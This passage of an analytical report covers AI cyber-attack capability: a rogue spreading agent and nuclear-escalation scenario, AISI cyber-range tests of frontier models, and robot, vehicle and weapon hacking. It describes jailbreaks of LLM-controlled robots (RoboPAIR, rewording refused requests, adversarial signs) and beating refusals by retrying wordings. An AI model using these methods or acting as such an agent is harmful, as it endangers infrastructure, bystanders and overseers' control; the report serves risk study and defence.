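An agent that spreads widely may also still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI models are too fragile to work unsupervised by arguing that network traffic is neatly labelled, unlike the images from a drone's camera. An agent can read from the labels where a message is going, but not how closing a particular valve would affect a town. Power stations and waterworks differ from one another, and some of the knowledge needed to damage them is in their engineers' heads, as Slayton found with Stuxnet. Attackers can sometimes cause disruption without this knowledge. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline locked up office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution.

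But the fuel was flowing again within a week. To kill as many people as the tsunami did, an agent would have to keep essential services down in many places for much longer, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, expects large attacks by agents that "we probably can't fully stop" but thinks societies can recover if they prepare. Recovery seems the more likely outcome, at least where operators can still run their equipment by hand.

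### Nuclear warning systems and machine speed

An agent could also cause a catastrophe by entering the wrong network and frightening a nuclear-armed government, even if it survived only briefly and damaged no power stations.

An intruder who wants to read the messages in a missile-warning system may need much the same access as one who wants to disable it, so a defender who detects the intrusion has to guess its purpose. If the government believes it is about to lose its warning system or its ability to give orders, it has a reason to act while it still can. The intrusion may even be accidental, because some satellites and communication networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An AI agent ordered to disrupt an army's conventional communications could enter the nuclear system without recognising it.

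Such systems have had serious flaws. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, described a fault from the 1990s that could have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic.

Yet decades of intrusions have rarely led to serious escalation, and no state treated NotPetya as grounds for war. Governments usually had days or weeks to find out what had happened and talk to each other. Automated agents could leave them too little time to do either. Suppose two sides' agents answer each other's moves in ten seconds, and officers need ten minutes to notice, check the facts and reach someone on the other side. The agents will have made sixty moves by then, and if the first was a mistake, the officers will also have to explain the moves that followed.

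This danger depends on how much freedom commanders give their agents. An agent that must ask permission before entering a new network, or before answering an attack with a larger one, cannot make sixty moves on its own. Nuclear-armed states have indicated that they want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That helps, but it does not cover an agent that strays into a warning system during an ordinary mission. Just Security recommends realistic testing before use, live monitoring, a built-in way to shut the agent down and a narrow list of permitted targets. Leaving nuclear command systems off that list would be an obvious start, but the agent would still need a way to recognise which system it had entered.

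### The proposed remedies

Dubber and Lazar propose three kinds of remedy. The first is counter-proliferation, meaning that states should not leak offensive tools or hand capable agents to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing weights or training code. This would keep agents away from careless users, but it would not reduce the risk of an accident by the state that built the agent.

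The second is defensive research on systems that spot unusual behaviour in infrastructure networks, tools that trace copying in its early stages, decoys that lure an agent into isolated computers, and corrupted data that could disable it. Much of this would have to work against a kind of agent that nobody has yet encountered.

The third proposal is to make infrastructure easier to run without its networks. Operators would divide their systems into segments, keep manual controls and store essential records offline. This is the most convincing of their proposals, because a waterworks that staff can run by hand is also safer against criminals and software faults. The advice is old, and Dubber and Lazar blame cost and misplaced confidence for the failure to follow it.

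Skeptics doubt that a ban would work, because offensive tools are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and a state cannot show inspectors its exploits without making them useless. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent. This second worry is less persuasive, because governments could agree on limits, for example on entering nuclear command systems, and still pay for manual controls.

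Dubber and Lazar put no probability on their scenario. It needs only four of its steps to hold, because a rogue agent need not have been built for retaliation. If each of the four had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 6 per cent chance. Reasoning about states' incentives cannot settle which figure is closer, but testing how well models carry out a complete attack and how well they copy themselves can narrow the uncertainty about two of the steps.

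## Controlled tests of how well AI can attack

The most direct way to learn whether an AI model can carry out a complete attack is to tell it to break into a practice network. Most public results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI started by asking models questions in a chat window and has had to build harder tests as the models improved.

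### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. AISI sorts its challenges into four difficulty levels. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level challenges 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

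Unlike these challenges, which each test a single skill, a cyber range tests whether a model can combine many. The tester builds a simulated network, gives the model a computer connected to it and states a goal. The model then runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. The attempt fails if the model uses up its allowance of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, before achieving the goal.

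AISI's range "The Last Ones" divides an attack on a company network into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers record how many steps a model completes, and they count the attack as completed only if the model reaches the end.

ExploitBench tests how well AI models can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* attributes the benchmark to Carnegie Mellon University. It includes 41 tasks about flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code at the lowest level to arbitrary code execution at the highest, which means making the program run whatever the attacker wants. Because the benchmark gives partial credit,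 a model can earn a fair score without ever producing an exploit that gives an intruder full control.

### From half an attack to a whole one

In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reported that AI had completed more than half of a simulated attack. An attempt cost about £65, the figure Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, had said that AI systems could not yet carry out long attacks by themselves, but that statement was soon out of date.

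Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The model was still improving up to that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced more completions.

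Other conditions made the task easier. The model already had access to the network, which it would first have to gain in a real attack. The range had no defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

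OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons.

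AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate. It was unclear at the time whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

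### An open-weight model completes the range

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

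Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, scoring 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24 per cent, and ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* puts the average for the leading American models at 76 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20.

A model this weak at writing exploits could still take over a network because the testers had built in a route for it to find. Following such a route probably depends more on persistence and keeping track of findings than on difficult exploits. This explanation fits the results of a second evaluator, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of its attack across several systems and recovered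 from failed approaches. But the model had no verified success on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges built on real systems.

TechInformed points out that the single completion does not show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real company networks. The test again had no defenders and no penalty for noisy commands. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks, so they made little difference to the result. Anyone who downloads the model therefore gets roughly what the institutes tested, unlike users of a closed model.

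Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt:

*chance of completing the attack = (chance of completing each step)³²*

Working backwards from the results on The Last Ones gives the success rate per step that each model would need:

| Model | Completed attempts | Success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
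| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 of 10 | 93.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step by about five percentage points is enough to raise its completion rate from one in ten attempts to six in ten. This calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard, which they are not. If they were, the April version of Claude Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22, so it failed mostly at later steps. A model that learns to get past one or two hard steps can quickly go from never finishing to finishing often, which helps explain why statements about what AI could not do went out of date within weeks.

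### A network with no planted route

In April AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By December it had a much harder range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can discover an attack path that nobody planted.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and automated software on the computers looks for malicious activity. The model started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's Windows systems. To complete the attack,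 it had to obtain the stored password data of the main administrator account in the research section. The testers gave it this goal but no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so this result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra never fails. But the difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

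GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

During those hours, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. None of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. An attack that takes 42 hours of experiments needs planning and error recovery, which Csernatoni and Pawlak still considered weak in July. Their assessment is therefore out of date, at least for a single intrusion.

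The hypothetical human team in the earlier comparison spent $50,000 for each success. An agent costs $168 per attempt, so its success rate would have to fall to about one in 300 before each success cost as much. Good defences on a real network might reduce the rate that far, but nobody can work out the real rate from tests on a range with no defenders.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

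AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models therefore skipped a stage the designers had intended, which is a serious weakness in a test of a complete attack. The error does not fully explain the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded. Real networks also contain configuration errors, and specialists who were trying to build a secure network missed this one.

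Two other conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The computers also lacked recent security fixes, since their software dated from before September 2026.

The effect of the network's simplicity is harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, while most organisations now rely on cloud companies to check who is logging in, so a method that worked on Zero Energy may not work on their networks. But Zero Energy also has no real users or forgotten old equipment, so it lacks some of the weaknesses of a real company, where a bookkeeper might open a malicious invoice or an old web application might be missed, as one was at Equifax.

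The test may also have understated what the models can do. Zorz reports that AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though many real attackers would want to choose the target themselves and step in when the model gets stuck.

The jump from no successes to a perfect record also exaggerates the difference between the models, because the range has one goal and gives no credit for almost reaching it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 226 challenges of FrontierCyber. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent), which is a large improvement but a smaller gap than the range results suggest. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against the fully hardened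 targets in the set, so the Zero Energy result is not proof that it can defeat every defence.

A different problem with exploit benchmarks is that the best models reach the maximum score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from published accounts of the older ones. The explanation matters little to a company that leaves old flaws unpatched, because an exploit works just as well if the model partly remembered it. The lower score is the better guide to how well the model can exploit newly known flaws.

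### Defenders and safeguards

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. A median run of more than 15 hours would give such a team time to notice the attack and disconnect a machine. The models also had no reason to avoid detection, so the test does not measure how well they could hide or how much hiding would slow them down.

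Alias Robotics says in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that the success rate of attacks in its cyber ranges fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when its automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. At the upper end, more than half of the attacks still worked. The company promotes its own defensive software, so these figures need an independent test.

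AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests with safeguards on, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If an attacker tries ten wordings of a request, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one will get through 59 per cent of the time. However, a long attack needs many such requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky and limits them more strictly. Safeguards therefore probably stop many casual users and slow determined ones, but they do little against someone who has stolen the model's weights.

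The tests without safeguards are important because of OpenAI's own rules. A model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second condition, although one small simulated network cannot represent hardened targets in general.

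KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the December result "a significant step up in cyber capability". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, a week earlier, the agency had described a marked rise since September in real attacks that used AI, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. Real attackers were therefore succeeding with much less capability than the models showed on Zero Energy.

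### Simulated industrial controls

None of these company networks contained a machine that could hurt anyone. AISI has a separate range for such machines, Cooling Tower, which Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes as a simulated industrial control system.

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April. It got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial controls. In May the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 per cent. But even one completion shows that a model can get through the ordinary computers and finish an attack on simulated industrial controls.

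Completing Cooling Tower is still some way short of wrecking a real plant. The builders of a range have to supply everything the attack requires, including information about how the equipment works, so the model does not have to gather the unwritten knowledge for which the Stuxnet attackers needed spies. It also does not have to deal with operators who hear a pump sound different and investigate.

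The December results do not add to this evidence because Zero Energy, despite its name, simulates a research company, and its goal was control of Windows computers. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better at attacking industrial controls than the model that completed Cooling Tower in May, since an intruder often has to cross an office network first. The damage it could then do depends on the machines, including whether they have mechanical safety devices that software cannot switch off.

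## Attacks on cars, robots and industrial machines

Most of the public evidence about attacks on real machines comes from researchers who buy a car or a robot, hack it and publish what they did. There are far fewer known hostile attacks that had physical effects.

An intruder could attack a modern forklift in five ways. Three are through its network connection, the channel the maker uses to send new software, and the link to the maker's cloud service, which lets the owner track the forklift by phone. An attacker can also cause false readings in the cameras and other sensors it uses to steer, without touching the software. The newest machines also contain a language model that turns spoken or written instructions into movement, and an attacker may be able to use such instructions to cause the wrong movement.

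### A Jeep on the highway

From 2010, researchers showed that they could send false commands to a car's physical systems. Critics replied that an attacker would need to get close to the car first. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) showed that an attacker could send such commands remotely to an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

In July 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and could then change the car's speed and control its brakes, transmission and wipers. CERT/CC warned in a public security notice, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), that Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models with the same system might also be vulnerable.

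Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software after hackers took control of a Jeep and US safety regulators urged it to act. The company knew of no other such attack. IBTimes UK's *Fiat-Chrysler releases fix for 1.4m vehicles after hackers take control* quotes its defence that the attack "required unique and extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle" and a lot of time. The work did take long: Fortune (2015) reports that the two hackers had spent a year on such research. But the need for physical access protects owners less than it seems to, because an attacker can study one Jeep at home and then attack somebody else's.

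### Updates that the machine does not check

A machine that installs software over the air needs a way to tell its maker's software from an intruder's. The usual method is a digital signature, a code that only the maker can produce and that the machine checks before installing anything. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) found that the update service on a window-cleaning robot, the HOBOT S7 Pro, accepted test data from a nearby device without requiring a signature or a login.

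The researchers used harmless test data, so they showed that the robot would accept a stranger's update but not that it would run one. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a co-author of the paper, calls replacing the robot's software "trivially achievable", which is probably right but goes beyond what the test showed.

An AI agent called CAI did much of the searching. The researchers gave it only the name of each product. People guided it and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' own servers. The team found 38 vulnerabilities in about seven hours across the window cleaner, a robotic lawnmower and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. Two of them came from reading code and have no working exploit.

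The paper says that this used to take months of specialised research, but it estimates that human experts would need 33 hours, less than five times as long as the agent took. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Needing less skill could matter more than saving time. IOActive argues in its post that robots were once protected because attacking them took expertise, which is now available to anyone who can run such an agent. The experiment did not test this, because robot security specialists guided the agent.

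The team tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

### The maker's cloud service

The lawnmower, a Hookii Neomow, contained a password shared by every mower of its kind. Using the password from this one purchased mower, the researchers reached the maker's server, where they listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

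A flaw in Shark robot vacuums had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the cloud service. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a researcher known as tokay0 took the certificate from one vacuum he bought and used it to control a second, including its camera. He watched one region of the service for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of which gave a reply linked to the command feature. He did not try to control any of those vacuums, so the figure only roughly indicates how many the flaw exposed. Nobody has reported that criminals used the flaw.

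SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw on its own servers by 20 July 2026. Owners didn't have to do anything, which is much better than having to recall 1.4 million cars.

### Fooling the sensors

Driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If someone fools one sensor, the others' readings should conflict with its readings. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on these sensors and found that most had tested attacks on only one kind of sensor at a time.

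Khan and colleagues then simulated an attack on two kinds of sensor at once, combining an infrared laser with false lidar signals. The car's software became confident that it had detected an object that was not there. The simulation shows that sensors can agree and still be wrong. On a real road, the attacker would also have to keep both signals aimed at a moving car. Khan and colleagues list the lack of real-world testing among the main gaps in the field.

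Some attacks need only simple materials. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes how researchers from Munich, who presented their work in August, misled a car by putting special tape over its lidar or camera. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are on the outside. Other researchers have altered traffic signs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one such attack, GhostStripe, which makes software misread a sign that looks normal to people.

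All of these attacks require someone to go to a particular car or stretch of road. An attacker could use them to harm a chosen victim, but they are a poor way to attack thousands of cars, and better AI does little to change that.

### Talking a robot into it

A "jailbreak" is a way to make a language model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether jailbreaks also work when the model controls a machine. The targets were a driving model called Dolphins, a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that took voice commands through GPT-3.5.

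Their program, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to write a request and sends it to the robot's model. A second model scores how harmful the reply is, and a third scores whether the robot could carry it out. The first model uses both scores to improve the request, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried each of seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, five times on each system.

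| System | Plain request | Repeated with less detail | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal wheeled robot | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 robot dog | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR succeeded every time, but the results in the middle column are more worrying. After the model refused, the researchers asked again and left out the part that made the task harmful. Telling a robot dog to walk forward a metre and sit down is harmless unless the dog is carrying a bomb, and the model's refusals depend mainly on how a request is worded. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes RoboPAIR and similar methods as needing a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model. Those requirements offer little protection if rewording the request works almost as well.

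The successes differed in kind, because Dolphins only wrote driving plans about short video clips, while an attempt on the Go2 counted only if the robot performed the movement. The models are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Someone who already controls a robot dog can usually walk it into a person without a jailbreak, so the danger is greater when the robot also takes instructions from strangers.

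Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, showed that a stranger can give such instructions with a printed sign. They attacked models that understand both images and text, using a program that searched for the wording, colour, size and position most likely to make a model obey. In one case, a sign reading "Proceed" did not make a driving model move past pedestrians until the sign's colours were changed. In simulation, the signs worked up to 72.8 per cent of the time on a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, and up to 95.5 per cent on a drone tracking an object. They also worked at least 87 per cent of the time on a small real vehicle. The attacker did not need access to the model's weights but did know what instructions the model had received, which would be harder to find out if the target were a drone from a careful manufacturer.

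Attackers can also manipulate a robot by speaking to it. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 in which spoken words led an AI-steered Unitree Go2 robot dog to attack a person.

### From one robot to the next

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in four robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the Go2 and the G1 humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then be used to find and hijack others nearby. The example attack they published only restarted a robot.

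The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Earlier that year, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) had described an open web service that let anyone locate Unitree's Go1 robot dogs and watch their camera feeds.

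Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, spent about three months on the G1 and found a new way into it in 2026. Unitree's cloud service would give any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. With the key and other flaws, Laflamme could take over a G1 by Bluetooth and switch off its collision detection, which matters because the robot weighs about 40 kilograms. He then passed the attack from one robot to another.

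He used only two robots in one room, so the test shows that the attack can spread but not how far. An outbreak grows only if each hijacked robot hijacks more than one other on average. That could happen in a warehouse with dozens of G1s, but it is very unlikely among single robots in scattered laboratories.

Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid him a reward. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the check blocks the attack in the form he demonstrated. Unitree took longer to address the flaws inside the robot, releasing new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

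### Attacks with physical effects

The best-known hostile attacks on machines came from states or groups linked to them, and most took months or years to prepare.

| Attack | Physical effect | Human preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Years of work, with spies and test equipment |
| Ukrainian power cut, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours | Six months or more inside three power companies |
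| Ukrainian power cut, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost electricity for about an hour | Months of access and a program written for grid equipment |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down twice | About three years after the first intrusion |
| Dam at Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | A valve stood open for about four hours | Apparently little beyond getting past a weak password |
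| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Damaged controllers, but no loss of power or heat | Months inside one plant, and factory-set passwords at others |

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers took over the power companies' control screens and opened the circuit breakers themselves, one after another. Ukrainian engineers drove out to close them by hand. In a 2016 attack, a program sent the commands to the breakers automatically. The program also contained code meant to disable protective equipment, which could have led to lasting damage, but a programming mistake stopped that code from working.

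Triton had a more dangerous aim. The intruders reached the safety controllers, separate computers that shut a plant down before it explodes or releases poisonous gas. Errors in the intruders' code seem to have made these controllers shut the plant down, which led engineers to discover the attack. The intruders had years of access and still failed to make their software work properly on such specialised equipment.

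The most important recent case took place in Poland on 29 December 2025. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, attackers struck many wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. At the farms, they logged in to the control equipment with factory-set passwords that nobody had changed. Operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heating stayed on. The attackers compromised about 30 sites in one day because so many of them had the same weaknesses.

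Investigators disagree about who did it. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* says CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security firms Dragos and ESET suggest Sandworm, the military intelligence group widely blamed for the Ukrainian power cuts. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that a language model wrote the main part of the program that erased files at the manufacturing company. Overwriting files is easy to program, so AI would have saved these attackers little work.

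### Why there are so few

The demonstrations are a poor guide to how common such flaws are. Each shows that one product had a flaw at one time, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts. They also choose products they can afford, which is one reason so many have studied Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, severely criticised Unitree's G1 but called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

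The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, published a broader database of known flaws on 2 December 2026. It had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90 per cent of those in AI software. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously endanger people. Attackers therefore have many flaws to exploit, so a shortage of flaws does not explain why physical attacks are rare.

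Attacks may seem rare partly because the public does not hear about all of them. Stuxnet's victims long mistook the damage for ordinary breakdowns. CERT Polska (2026) did not reveal until August that the December attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant, by a route involving a private mobile network. The investigation took more than three months. Still, a long blackout or an explosion in a city would be hard to keep secret.

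The difficulty of these attacks explains more. The 2016 program and Triton both contained mistakes one would expect from people who could not rehearse on the real plant. AI should weaken this explanation the most, though more for some machines than for others. It can shorten the search for flaws in a robot that anyone can buy, as the seven-hour test suggests, but an AI agent that writes better code still has no copy of a petrochemical plant to test it on.

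Criminals probably leave consumer robots alone because they have little to gain from attacking them. IOActive researchers demonstrated ransomware on two SoftBank robots in 2018, but a criminal who disables a robot lawnmower cannot demand much ransom. The owner of forty disabled forklifts might pay much more. AI weakens this explanation too wherever a stoppage is expensive, because it makes attacks cheaper.

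Restraint is harder to judge from outside. A state that can cut off another country's electricity may hold back for fear of retaliation or to save its access for a war. The attacks on Ukraine and Poland show that this restraint has limits. An attack in January 2024 left about 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv without heating in freezing weather. Restraint keeps attacks rare only while the few people able to carry them out have something to lose. AI gives a cautious government no new reason to attack, but it could make attacks possible for people with nothing to lose. They would probably begin with poorly protected equipment like the valve at Bremanger, because attacking it doesn't require three years of access or a knowledge of chemistry.

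## Audits and tests of AI-enabled military systems

The best public evidence on how well American weapons resist cyber-attack is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines the US government's work for Congress. The GAO reviewed reports by Pentagon test teams that had attacked weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every weapon had flaws that could have stopped it from doing its job, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

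### How the testers got in

Each test team acted as an enemy, while the weapon's operators had to notice the attack and respond. Once inside, the testers tried to gain more privileges until they controlled the system. One two-person team needed an hour to get in and a day to take full control. Another team watched the operators' screens live, and a third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

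Few of these attacks needed much skill. Several teams looked up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the factory settings. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

A Pentagon test official told the auditors that the nine seconds it took to guess a password meant little, since a determined enemy could spend months on it. That point is fair, but the results on detection are more worrying. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and operators missed another team that deliberately made its activity obvious. When testers rebooted one system, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed on its own. Another system's intrusion alarm was always red, so its users had stopped paying attention to it.

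Developers did not always fix the flaws that testers found. An earlier assessment of one weapon had listed 20 flaws, and the developers had corrected only one when the next team used the same flaws to take control of the weapon. The officials in charge blamed a contractor's error.

Programme offices, which manage the purchase of each weapon, often discounted the results. Some officials objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that an enemy can spend years on a weapon, whereas most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks and one team had only 41 hours. The extra information makes up for the shorter time. The testers' argument is stronger, especially as they also worked under restrictions that an enemy would ignore. One team, for example, was not allowed to target a contractor's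 network that the weapon relied on.

Other officials were confident about weapons that nobody had tested. Several pointed out that their systems had no direct internet connection, but a weapon's radio and radar receivers also take in outside signals.

The audit is a limited guide to today's weapons. Developers may have fixed some of the flaws before troops received the weapons, and the tests came before the armed forces made much use of large AI models.

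### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Pentagon had started to improve its weapon cybersecurity before the audit came out. From 2014 it issued or revised at least 15 policies on the subject, and Congress ordered it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon by the end of 2019. But people need to check that the armed services follow such policies.

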